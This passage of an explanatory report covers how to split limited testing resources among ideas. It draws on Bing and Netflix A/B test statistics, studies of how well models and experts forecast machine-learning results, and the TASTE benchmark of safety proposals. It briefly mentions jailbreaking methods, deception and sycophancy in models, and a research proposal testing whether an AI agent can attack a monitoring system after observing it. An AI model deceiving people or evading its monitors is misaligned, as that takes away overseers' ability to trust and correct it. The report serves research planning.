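| 1 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.02 |

Two large tests are worth about 16 times as much as 20 small ones. A test in five units is so noisy that it would almost never overturn the company's pessimistic forecast. Under a normal prior, almost no effects are large enough to stand out anyway.

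### What the Bing tests showed

For the 2018 draft, Azevedo and colleagues kept 1,505 Bing tests after removing those with signs of technical faults, and analysed 1,466 of them. The average test had about 19 million users and lasted 11 days. The main measure was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The measured changes had a standard deviation of 0.063 percent, but the largest was a gain of 1.525 percent, about 24 standard deviations above the average. The typical idea was slightly harmful, so adopting all of them would have made Bing worse.

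The draft's estimate of the tail exponent for the success rate was 1.15. A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses 1.31, and both values are far below 3. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the Bing study in which the top 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of the historical gains. Among 1,466 tests, 2 percent is about 29 ideas.

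Under the draft's fitted model, a test with 1 million users has 75 percent of the value of a test with 20 million. Twenty of the smaller tests would therefore be worth 15 times as much as one large test, if Bing had enough equally good ideas. Azevedo and colleagues also calculated how much total gains would rise if Bing tested 20 percent more ideas with the same total number of users. The predicted increase was 18.49 percent in the draft and 17.05 percent in the later version. These figures come from the model, not from an actual change at Bing.

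The extra ideas might already exist. In some parts of Bing, about 20 percent of developed ideas failed earlier checks, including human ratings of quality, and never reached an A/B test. Azevedo and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggested that these checks predicted A/B results poorly, so the rejected ideas may have been as good as the ones that were tested. A weak forecast does the most damage when a company uses it to exclude ideas altogether, because a small test would have taken few resources.

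The conclusion depends on what Bing measures. Two measures of how much people use Bing in the long run had estimated exponents of about 4 and 3.8, which would point towards larger tests. Bing's changes barely moved either measure, so these estimates are less certain. Azevedo and colleagues also warned against applying the Bing results to newer products or other fields.

Faulty tests can make a thin-tailed distribution look fat-tailed. If a technical error makes one version of a page load slowly, the test may show a huge effect unrelated to the idea being tested. Kohavi (2026) and co-authors, who have reviewed thousands of A/B tests, put typical improvements below 1 percent and rarely found any above 2 or 3 percent. An unusually large result therefore needs checking before anyone treats it as a rare success.

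### Shrinking a measured effect

The ideas with the best results also tend to have been lucky, a problem known as the winner's curse. Statisticians correct for it with shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards the average of past results. When the prior is normal, the corrected estimate is the posterior mean from the previous section.

Azevedo and colleagues give figures for a typical Bing test with 20 million users. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.0224 percent, and a normal prior fitted to past tests has an average of −0.0012 percent and a spread of 0.0182. If a test measures a gain of 0.081 percent, the corrected estimate is

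−0.0012 + (0.081 + 0.0012) × 0.0182²/(0.0182² + 0.0224²) ≈ 0.031

Shrinkage removes about 60 percent of the measured gain. A normal prior shrinks every result's distance from the average by the same proportion, but a fat-tailed prior does not. The overview's adoption thresholds show what the fat-tailed prior for Bing does to two results:

| Measured gain (%) | Corrected, normal prior | Corrected, fat-tailed prior |
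|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 0.081 | 0.031 | 0.050 |

Most Bing ideas do almost nothing, so a measured gain of 0.054 percent is probably luck. A gain of 0.081 percent is harder to explain by luck, and under the fat-tailed prior, real effects of that size are common enough to be plausible. A company that wrongly assumed a normal prior would overestimate its modest successes and underestimate its large ones.

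The usual 5 percent significance rule fits Bing poorly. If implementing an idea costs nothing, Bing should adopt any idea whose measured gain is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. An idea with no effect would reach that threshold 32 percent of the time. If implementation costs as much as a 0.01 percent gain is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors, which an idea with no effect would reach less than 1 percent of the time.

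### Whole programmes, screening and confirmation

Many small tests can be better than a few large ones even when the tails are thin. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) fitted normal distributions, which have thin tails, to the results of three testing programmes at Netflix. For one of them, with 250 million users available, the best plan was to run far more tests than Netflix does, each with far fewer users.

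Under a normal prior, each test has an efficient size, at which its value per user is highest. If a company has enough ideas, the best number of tests is roughly its budget divided by this size. In the example with business units, the efficient size is about 38 units, so a company with 100 units should run two or three tests and a company with 1,000 units should run about 26. Concentrating on a handful of ideas is right only when the budget covers no more than a handful of tests of the efficient size.

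When Sudijono and colleagues added a fixed cost for each test, the best number of tests fell, but it was still at least several times the number Netflix runs. In a simulated programme, the 5 percent rule could lose nearly 80 percent of the possible gains. For the Netflix programme, the rule was optimal only if implementing an idea was expensive or if the company weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains.

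A company can also use different test sizes at different stages. Yang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation*, distinguish screening, which picks out ideas worth pursuing, from confirmation, which measures their effects precisely. For screening, they divide a fixed number of users among tests to minimize the highest chance of missing a real effect in any test. Each test's share is proportional to the square of the ratio between its noise and the size of the effect it needs to detect. If two equally noisy tests need to detect effects of 2 points and 4 points, the first gets four times as many users. An even split would instead make their estimates equally precise.

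This rule can conflict with the lesson from Bing. The rule assigns the most users to ideas with small effects because those are the easiest to miss, but a company whose ideas have fat-tailed effects loses little by missing most of the small ones. The rule suits a team that wants to give every proposal a fair chance of passing, but if the goal is the largest total improvement, the team should accept some missed small effects.

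The rule also requires an estimate of the noise, and a small pilot study usually gives one that is too low. If the noise is normally distributed and a researcher estimates its variance from three training runs, the estimate is too low 63 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore raise pilot estimates before using them to divide the sample.

### Do alignment interventions have fat tails?

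It isn't clear whether the effects of alignment interventions have a fat upper tail, and the answer depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Chen and colleagues scored interventions by how much of the gap to a perfect score they closed, so no intervention could score above 1. A score with an upper limit can't have a fat upper tail in the mathematical sense. In practice, it matters whether a few interventions account for most of the improvement, and whether their effects are large enough to detect in one training run.

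How impressive an intervention looks can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one intervention reduces a model's deception rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, and another reduces it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Both cut deception tenfold, but the first gain is 9 percentage points and the second is 0.9. If every deceptive answer does the same harm, percentage points are the right scale. If the developer will release the model only once the rate is below 0.2 percent, the smaller gain may be the one that matters.

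Chen and colleagues' AI agents tried 1,601 methods, but a tail is hard to identify in their results. The agents saw one another's results and built on the best ones, so many methods were variations on an earlier success. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Counting high scores would therefore count the same good idea many times. The overall score also obscures part of the distribution, because any method that fails to improve even one benchmark gets a zero.

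A more useful record would include every test, with the forecast made beforehand, the separate benchmark scores, the number of training runs and the variation between runs. Azevedo and colleagues needed ideas that engineers had considered about equally promising, because mixing strong and weak candidates gives a misleading picture of what to expect from either. An alignment team could use its forecasts to separate ordinary proposals from favourites and estimate a prior for each group.

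Even a good record of past tests may be too short to estimate the shape of the tail. The top 2 percent of 1,466 tests is 29 results, but for 100 tests it is only two. Even with 30 extreme results, an estimated exponent of 3 has a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be on the wrong side of the dividing line. A team with a few dozen past tests should treat the tail's shape as unknown and repeat any unusually good result, since a flaw in the training code or the benchmark could have produced it.

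### When the sample is a training run

Bing can reduce a test from 20 million users to 1 million, but an alignment team needs at least one training run to test an intervention, and asking the trained model more questions is no substitute for a second run. The team often has to choose between testing three interventions once each and testing one intervention three times.

Suppose the forecasts are normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the team has already measured the original model accurately. If the average forecast is zero, testing three interventions once each is worth 1.33 points in total, while testing one intervention three times is worth 0.60. If the average forecast is −3, the repeated test is worth about four times as much as the three single tests, although neither plan is worth much. So even with thin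 tails, a team should usually spread its runs across more interventions unless it expects most of them to do harm.

Using a smaller model or a shorter benchmark can introduce a different kind of error from using a smaller group of users. Bing's test with fewer users measures the same effect as its larger one, but with more noise. An intervention may have a different effect on a small model than on a large one, and repeating the small test will not remove the difference. Short tests would also reveal little about interventions against the failures that Chen and colleagues expect only after days of agent work, even if those interventions had enormous effects.

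### When a missed side effect is costly

Bing's adoption rule lets an idea's expected gains offset its expected losses. An alignment team can use the same rule, but it has to include harms that its main benchmark doesn't measure. Suppose an intervention is expected to reduce deception by 3 points but has a 2 percent chance of a side effect as bad as losing 200 points. Its expected value is 3 − 0.02 × 200, or −1, so the team should not deploy it yet. If the intervention then passes a check that detects the side effect 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance of the side effect falls to about 0.2 percent, and the expected value rises to about 2.6.

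Checking for a rare harm may take a much larger sample than testing for the benefit. If an intervention makes a model behave dangerously in one conversation in 1,000, there is a 74 percent chance that a test with 300 conversations will include no dangerous behaviour. With 3,000 conversations, the chance falls to 5 percent. A single run might show a large drop in deception but give almost no information about this harm.

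Missing a harmful result can also distort later decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how undetected errors in alignment research could wrongly convince developers that they had aligned a model. Those developers would have no reason to pay for another test. Weighting measured losses 60 times as heavily as gains would not help, because the harmful result would be missing from the data.

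A team can still use small tests to screen interventions, as long as it doesn't deploy one just because it passed. With 50 training runs, for example, it could test 30 interventions once each and then give the best four another five runs each. Looking for rare harms takes thousands of conversations, but the team could do this for those four alone, since the other 26 will not reach users.

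## Can anyone predict which machine-learning idea will work?

A developer that can test 20 of 100 ideas needs a forecast to choose the 20. At Bing, the checks used to choose ideas seem to have predicted results poorly. Since 2025, several groups have measured how well people and language models predict the results of machine-learning experiments. Most of these experiments tested ways to improve capability, such as accuracy on a task, rather than safety. They are useful here because the researchers could compare each forecast with a measured result.

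### Experts against a trained model

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for forecasting which machine-learning idea will work, described in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a model to break its own rules). The forecaster predicts which idea scored better.

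The researchers took ideas and results from papers at leading AI conferences. They paired two ideas only if the same paper had tested both, since different papers may use different settings. The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as better. They dropped ties and pairs tested on fewer than three benchmarks. This left 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and 6,000 older pairs for training.

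Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on the older pairs and gave it summaries of earlier papers. It got 77 percent of the test pairs right. With the summaries but not the extra training, it got about 52 percent. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25 percent, though Wen and colleagues call the 52 percent result no better than guessing.

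They also recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | 29 | 64.4% |

The second row overstates the experts' skill, because the researchers picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores. The sample is also small. The model beat the majority vote by seven pairs, and the margin of error on its score is about 14 points either way. It is safer to conclude that the experts showed no sign of skill on these pairs than that the model is much better.

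The experts didn't agree much either. On average, an expert sided with the majority 75 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 69 percent expected if five people each tossed a coin.

Researchers usually publish a new method because it beat older ones, and they rarely publish ideas that failed. The benchmark therefore mostly compares methods that somebody thought worth reporting, while a developer wants to know whether a new idea is better than doing nothing. The benchmark also drops ties, even though an alignment team may often find no difference.

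A model could exploit this by learning to recognise the paper's own method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea had won or lost. Other shortcuts had some influence. The researchers tested 289 features that might affect the model's predictions, such as how specialised an idea was. Accuracy averaged 81 percent when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69 percent when the losing idea did.

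The test closest to a developer's problem used 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models. An AI system had written half of them and researchers the other half. Other researchers then spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline. The model correctly predicted which performed better in 21 of them, or 63.6 percent. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

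There is better evidence that first impressions mislead, especially for ideas written by AI. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, and reviewers scored each idea before and after it was carried out. Scores fell significantly more for the AI-written ideas than for the experts' ideas. A developer that ranks a list of human and AI ideas by first impressions would probably test too many of the AI-written ones.

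### Smaller models and longer lists

A small model can learn to forecast which research idea will score higher. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which list the scores that different papers report on the same benchmark. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on most of the pairs. It got 77.1 percent of the remaining pairs right, compared with 61.1 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no such training. The small model did worse when the scores were closer, getting 71 percent of pairs right when the two scores were about one standard deviation apart and 86 percent when they were about two apart.

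The skill carried over to some new questions but not others. One version of the small model scored 67.5 percent on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. On 705 recent pairs from fields other than language processing, such as speech synthesis, the better versions scored 46 to 49 percent, about the same as GPT-5. Mule and colleagues also counted an answer as correct only if the model chose correctly with the pair shown in both orders. A model that guessed separately for each order would score 25 percent, while one that guessed once per pair and kept its answer would score 50 percent.

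The version that did best on both of these outside tests had learned to give very weak reasons, such as that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. A developer could use such a model to sort ideas but shouldn't rely on its explanations.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested two models on 18,438 pairs of programs that AI agents had written for 26 data-science tasks. The better model, DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the better program 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for a rule that always chose the more complex program. A developer with 100 ideas has to compare more than two at once, and when the model ranked a whole list, it put the best program first only 31 percent of the time. The rank correlation between its order and the true order was about 0.23, where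 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

Zheng and colleagues found that the model was more often right when it expressed more confidence. A developer could therefore accept the confident forecasts and test the doubtful ones. This pattern may not hold in other fields. In Scale Labs' *SciPredict*, which covers experiments in the natural sciences, leading models were about as accurate as human experts, but their confidence did not indicate which forecasts were reliable.

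### Forecasting the size of an effect

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models for a number instead. They used eight small tasks, including predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds, from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. For each task, each of three AI models started with a working program, then proposed and carried out 12 changes to it. This gave 288 ideas, of which 269 had usable results.

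The researchers wanted both good and bad results, so half the time they asked the models for changes that would improve the score, and half the time for plausible changes that would worsen it. The models often failed to do what was asked. When asked for an improvement, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced one 88 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62 percent and the Chinese model Kimi K3 only 52 percent.

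Scores on the eight tasks use different units, so Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of all the changes on that task. Five models then forecast the change for every idea. Each model saw the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the code that implemented it.

To score a model, the researchers plotted its forecasts against the actual changes and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in the forecasts that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the forecasts have no linear relationship with the results. R² is the square of the correlation here, so an R² of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.7. Doubling every forecast would leave R² unchanged, so a model can rank ideas well and still be wrong about the size of their effects, an error that shows up in the slope of the line.

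| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Opus 5.5's individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. In a task to predict which requests for a free pizza would succeed, it forecast that recording whether the giver's username was known would improve the score by 2.96σ, and the actual improvement was 2.75σ. In a task to identify dog breeds, it forecast that a stronger penalty on large parameter values would worsen the score by 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ.

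Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. The R² for Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.94 for spotting toxic comments to 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 down to 0.02. A forecaster's average accuracy on other people's tasks is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a new one. More reasoning helped the three strongest models, raising the R² for Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49. Models didn't favour their own ideas, which matters if a developer wants to use one model both to propose interventions and to rank them.

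Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they couldn't tell how much of the remaining error came from random variation in training. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reran 24 experiments from a different set nine times each with new seeds to estimate the error that even a perfect forecaster would make. They then had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between that minimum and the error from assuming that the next score would equal the last one. Forecasts could therefore get much better before random variation became the limit.

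### What an R² of 0.49 is worth

Bansal and colleagues also give a simple rule for converting R² into a gain. A developer who adopts the idea with the highest forecast gains, on average, √R² times as much as the best idea would provide, with both gains measured relative to the average idea. With an R² of 0.49, the developer gets an average of 70 percent of the best possible gain.

The rule assumes that forecasts and effects follow normal distributions and have a linear relationship. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation, which is √R² for a useful forecaster. Ideas with a forecast of f then have an average effect of

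r × f

Among 16 ideas, the highest forecast and the largest true effect each average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation r between forecasts and true effects is 0.7, the idea with the highest forecast has an average effect of 0.7 × 1.77, or 1.24. A developer who picks that idea has an average regret of 0.53, the difference between 1.77 and 1.24. With more ideas, the highest forecast and the largest effect both increase, but the chosen idea's average effect is still r times the average largest effect.

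The rule applies to a developer that adopts its favourite idea without testing it. A developer could instead test the three ideas with the highest forecasts and keep the best. The table shows the average share of the best idea's gain that the developer gets under the same assumptions, with 16 ideas and noise-free tests.

| R² of the forecasts | Adopt the favourite untested | Test three and keep the best |
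|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0% | 48% |
| 0.13 (Kimi K3) | 36% | 73% |
| 0.49 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 70% | 91% |

Three tests chosen using the worst forecaster's predictions do slightly better than the best forecaster's predictions without any tests. Three tests chosen using the best forecaster's predictions achieve most of what testing all 16 ideas would, for less than a fifth of the cost. Noise in the tests would reduce both figures in the last column for real forecasters, but the comparison shows why forecasts are more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them.

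The 70 percent figure could be too optimistic for two reasons. Most of the ideas in the study changed the score very little while a few changed it by more than 3σ, so the effects were not normally distributed. The researchers also deliberately asked for bad ideas, and differences are easier to forecast in a more varied group. If a developer's own list is more uniform, the predictable part of the variation might have half the standard deviation while the unpredictable part stays the same. R² would then fall from 0.49 to 0.19, and the favourite would yield 44 percent of the best gain instead of 70 percent.

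The rule measures improvement over the average idea, not over the current model. If the average idea makes the model worse by one standard deviation, the favourite among 16 improves on the current model by only 0.24 standard deviations, while the best idea improves on it by 0.77, so the developer gets 31 percent of the available improvement.

### Large effects and uncertain ideas

All five models underestimated large effects. Opus 5.5's forecasts had a slope of 0.61, which means it predicted an average gain of about 1.2σ for ideas that improved the score by 2σ. Kimi K3 predicted an average gain of about 0.5σ for such ideas.

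Scaling up every forecast to correct this would be a mistake. Some of the shortfall appears whenever forecasts are imperfect, because the ideas with the largest effects include many that did better than anyone could have expected. If a forecaster with an R² of 0.49 always gave the correct average for the information it had, its slope in this kind of plot would be 0.49. Opus 5.5 had a steeper slope, so its forecasts were slightly too extreme. Dividing R² by its slope shows that when Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 1σ, the actual gain averaged about 0.8σ.

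The shortfall still matters to a developer looking for rare successes, because most of them will have unremarkable forecasts. It does the most harm to high-variance ideas, whose value depends on a small chance of a very large gain. Suppose a new reward scheme has a 10 percent chance of reducing deception by 4 points, a data filter has a 90 percent chance of reducing it by 1 point, and each test costs the equivalent of 0.3 points. If failures are worth nothing, the reservation prices are

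reward scheme: 4 − 0.3/0.1 = 1.0

data filter: 1 − 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.67

The developer should test the reward scheme first. Suppose a forecaster gets the probabilities right but estimates each gain at 61 percent of its true size. The filter is still worth testing because its reservation price only falls to 0.28, but the reward scheme's falls to −0.56, so the developer never tests it.

A forecaster that gives one number can cause the same problem even if it underestimates nothing. The average effects of the two interventions are 0.4 and 0.9 points, so a ranking by average effect puts the filter first. Bansal and colleagues asked each model for a single predicted score, as most of these studies do when they ask for a number. A developer using Weitzman's rule would need separate forecasts of the chance of a large gain and its likely size.

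### Records of past experiments

The models in Bansal and colleagues' study had no results from earlier experiments on the same task. Wang and colleagues used their archive of past experiments to test how much such records help. They had Claude Opus 5 choose three changes from each group of 16 candidates, then calculated the regret. The table compares random choices, forecasts without records and forecasts with records from the same setup.

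| Experiments | Rank correlation without → with records | Regret, random choice | Regret, no records | Regret, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (bits per byte) | 0.62 → 0.90 | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 |
| Training a diffusion language model (bits per byte) | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.0109 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 |
| Further training on maths (percentage points) | 0.43 → 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
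| Reinforcement learning on code (percentage points) | 0.48 → 0.62 | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Speeding up a finished model (tokens per second) | 0.54 → 0.88 | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Giving forecasters records reduced regret in all five setups, by an average of 58 percent, and mattered more than the choice of forecaster. For the small language model, the weakest of 13 forecasters with records had a rank correlation of 0.64, slightly better than the strongest without them. Without records, Opus 5's correlation rose only from 0.61 at low reasoning effort to 0.65 at maximum, but with records it reached 0.89 at low effort.

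Some of the gains in the table are smaller than the noise. Three runs of the unchanged small language model had a standard deviation of 0.0054 bits per byte, about twice the regret without records. The maths model's runs varied by 0.586 points, again more than the regret without records. Since each record comes from one run, the best of 16 results may rank first by luck. The improvement for reinforcement learning on code is much larger, at 1.37 points, but Wang and colleagues give no estimate of the noise for that setup.

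In that setup, testing all 16 candidates would cost about $19,500 and testing three about $3,700, assuming average runs at $3 per GPU-hour. The forecasts with records used 34 earlier results, which would cost about $41,500 to produce. Running those experiments just to choose three of the 16 candidates would not be worthwhile, but a developer that has already run them and kept records of the failures can reuse the results for every later choice.

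Records from other setups can help too. For each of five small language models, Wang and colleagues withheld all of that model's results and supplied 244 records from the other four. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and the average regret fell by 52 percent. Regret rose slightly for only one model, Marin, though its rank correlation improved.

Records of past changes can lead to wrong predictions. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple predictor that finds the most similar past changes and takes the median of their gains. It predicted that one variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, would improve the target model, Nanochat, by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had usually helped the other models. But Nanochat's standard training already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had no records but could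 take into account a description of Nanochat's training, and it predicted that the variant would make the model worse by 0.035.

An alignment team could easily make the same mistake. Adding examples of honest answers may have helped several models that had few of them, but that is weak evidence that it will help a model already trained on thousands. A useful record therefore has to describe the starting model as well as the intervention and the result.

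Too many records can also be a problem. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied AI agents that improve a program step by step, keeping each change that works. A language model judged which of two proposed changes would do better, and the researchers counted only the cases where it gave the same answer whichever change came first. Early on, it was right in 82.8 percent of these cases. After three or more successful changes, its accuracy fell to 56.9 percent, although it gave consistent answers more often.

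Giving the judge the full history raised its late accuracy to 70.8 percent. Giving it a few records of similar changes, each labeled with whether the change had worked, raised that accuracy to 83.5 percent. Wang and colleagues got good results by supplying every record, so selecting a few isn't always necessary. A team could find out which works better for its own experiments by hiding some past results and forecasting them both ways.

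### When to run a test instead

Even a very short experiment can improve a prediction more than further thought. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested this on 1,000 pairs of machine-learning programs, leaving out pairs with nearly equal scores. Three leading models chose the better program 65 to 67 percent of the time by reading the code and earlier results, and combining their answers raised this to 69 percent. A model that could also run small experiments was right 78.5 percent of the time when given five minutes, 82.8 percent with 30 minutes, and 84.0 percent with four hours.

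Most of the benefit came in the first five minutes, so Foster and colleagues used a five-minute limit in a full trial. A research agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 tasks, and at each step it chose one of 15 candidate programs to run.

| How the agent chose | Average final score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Forecasts alone | 0.711 |
| Forecasts and five-minute experiments | 0.729 |
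| Running all 15, with the extra time not counted | 0.748 |

Both methods reached the random agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. The short experiments slowed progress at first because they used some of the 24 hours, but they led to a better final result. When the model shortened an experiment, using all the data gave more reliable results than using a sample, and removing parts of the training method, such as the learning-rate schedule, made the forecasts worse.

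A forecast is most useful for ranking ideas when they differ widely in quality and the developer has records from similar experiments. The results for close pairs suggest that it is much less useful for choosing between versions of one idea. In that case, running one of the versions, even briefly, may use less of the budget than choosing the wrong one.

Forecasts also leave a lot of uncertainty about each idea. Suppose the effects of a developer's ideas have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. After a forecast with an R² of 0.49, the remaining standard deviation is 2 × √(1 − 0.49), or about 1.4 points. A perfect test of an idea was worth 0.80 points before the forecast. If the forecast is zero, the test is still worth 0.57 points, a drop of less than a third. If the forecast is +2, and ideas with that forecast do average +2, the test is worth only 0.05 points. A developer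 that is willing to deploy untested interventions should therefore test the ideas with forecasts near zero and deploy those with strongly positive forecasts without testing them.

That reasoning is risky for alignment interventions, because the forecasts in these studies cover only the score an idea was meant to improve, not its side effects. The favourites need a test before deployment even when their main benefit seems almost certain.

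*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to predicting such harms. In its benchmark, a forecaster predicts whether training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour, and by more than harmless training would. The forecaster may see what happened when weaker models trained on the same data, which is a form of proxy test. Editing training data in response to the forecasts often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether the models behaved any better. The benchmark covers the harm that training data can do, not how well an intervention works. TASTE, the subject of the next section, covers proposals for safety research, but Jaffe and Sherburn point out that it compares a model's choices with experts' preferences rather than experimental results.

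## Expert judgment of safety proposals: the TASTE benchmark

Nobody has carried out most of the safety proposals a developer chooses among, so there are no results to check forecasts against. Some proposals, such as research into how future AI systems might behave, would be hard to score even after they were carried out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses the judgment of experienced safety researchers as the standard. The benchmark, released in August 2026, measures how often an AI model prefers the same proposal as the researchers.

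### Building the benchmark

An AI model wrote the proposals in TASTE. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer a question that might have led to each one, and added some questions of their own. For each of the 45 questions they kept, the model generated 80 new proposals, which automated filters and some human review cut to three. This left 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each. One was to test whether an AI agent can attack a monitoring system more successfully after seeing how the system behaves.

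Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and a 5 meant an idea at the level of a full-time alignment researcher. Four researchers judged the three proposals for each question. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question.

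The four researchers held their discussions in pairs, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of the two in the other pair. The table shows how often they agreed. Random preferences would agree 50 percent of the time.

| Preferences counted | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, and before discussion, agreement varied only modestly with confidence. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up about a fifth of the post-discussion comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57 percent agreement, so the conversations seem to have added something that averaging could not, such as one partner correcting the other's misreading.

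For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. The two proposals in a pair could answer different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so the researchers limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy on these pairs, meaning agreement with the researcher who supplied the label, at 77 percent. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. They also report a more usual measure, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. That measure is 83 percent but covers just 50 pairs. Without the four most common proposals,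 the 77 percent estimate falls to about 70 percent on 52 pairs.

Two researchers supplied 38 and 27 of the 92 labels, so their preferences account for 71 percent of the benchmark. The pairs are also easier than many real choices, because a confident researcher had already seen a large difference between the proposals. A developer choosing between the 20th and 21st proposals on a list of 100 should expect agreement closer to the 53 percent the researchers started with.

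### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between 41 and 60 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored highest. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. If 19 people took the test by tossing coins, the best of them would score at least 60 percent about half the time. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 had real skill, though. Its score rose from 48 percent at low reasoning effort to 60 percent at maximum, and it scored 62 percent on the 52 pairs without the most common proposals.

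Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance, at 51 percent and 48 percent respectively, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Some models were sensitive to the order of the proposals. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals, the most sensitive model's stated probability moved by 25 percentage points on average. The probability also moved by 16 points when they repeated the question in the same order, which means that much of the change was random. Fable 5's answers moved by only 4 points in either case. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though the researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders.

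The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. They had been given the researchers' scoring guide, with its instruction to judge the idea itself because every proposal answered its question well enough. Yet when two proposals shared a question, 42 percent of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models by 17 points on the 18 pairs with a shared question.

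This weakness matters because developers often have to choose between several proposals for the same problem. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it judged 69 percent of pairs from different questions correctly, but only 31 percent of pairs from the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a developer using a model to rank proposals could leave out the question and show the model each pair in both orders.

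Seeing examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments helped some models but not others. In their explanations, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which training techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

### Ten minutes per proposal

Both the researchers and the models had little time to think. The researchers had 90 minutes to score the 15 proposals for five questions and another 60 minutes to discuss them, which is about six minutes of individual work and four minutes of discussion per proposal. The main models averaged a few thousand tokens or fewer per answer. A developer considering a $60,000 training run could afford to give both people and models much longer, which might improve their judgments.

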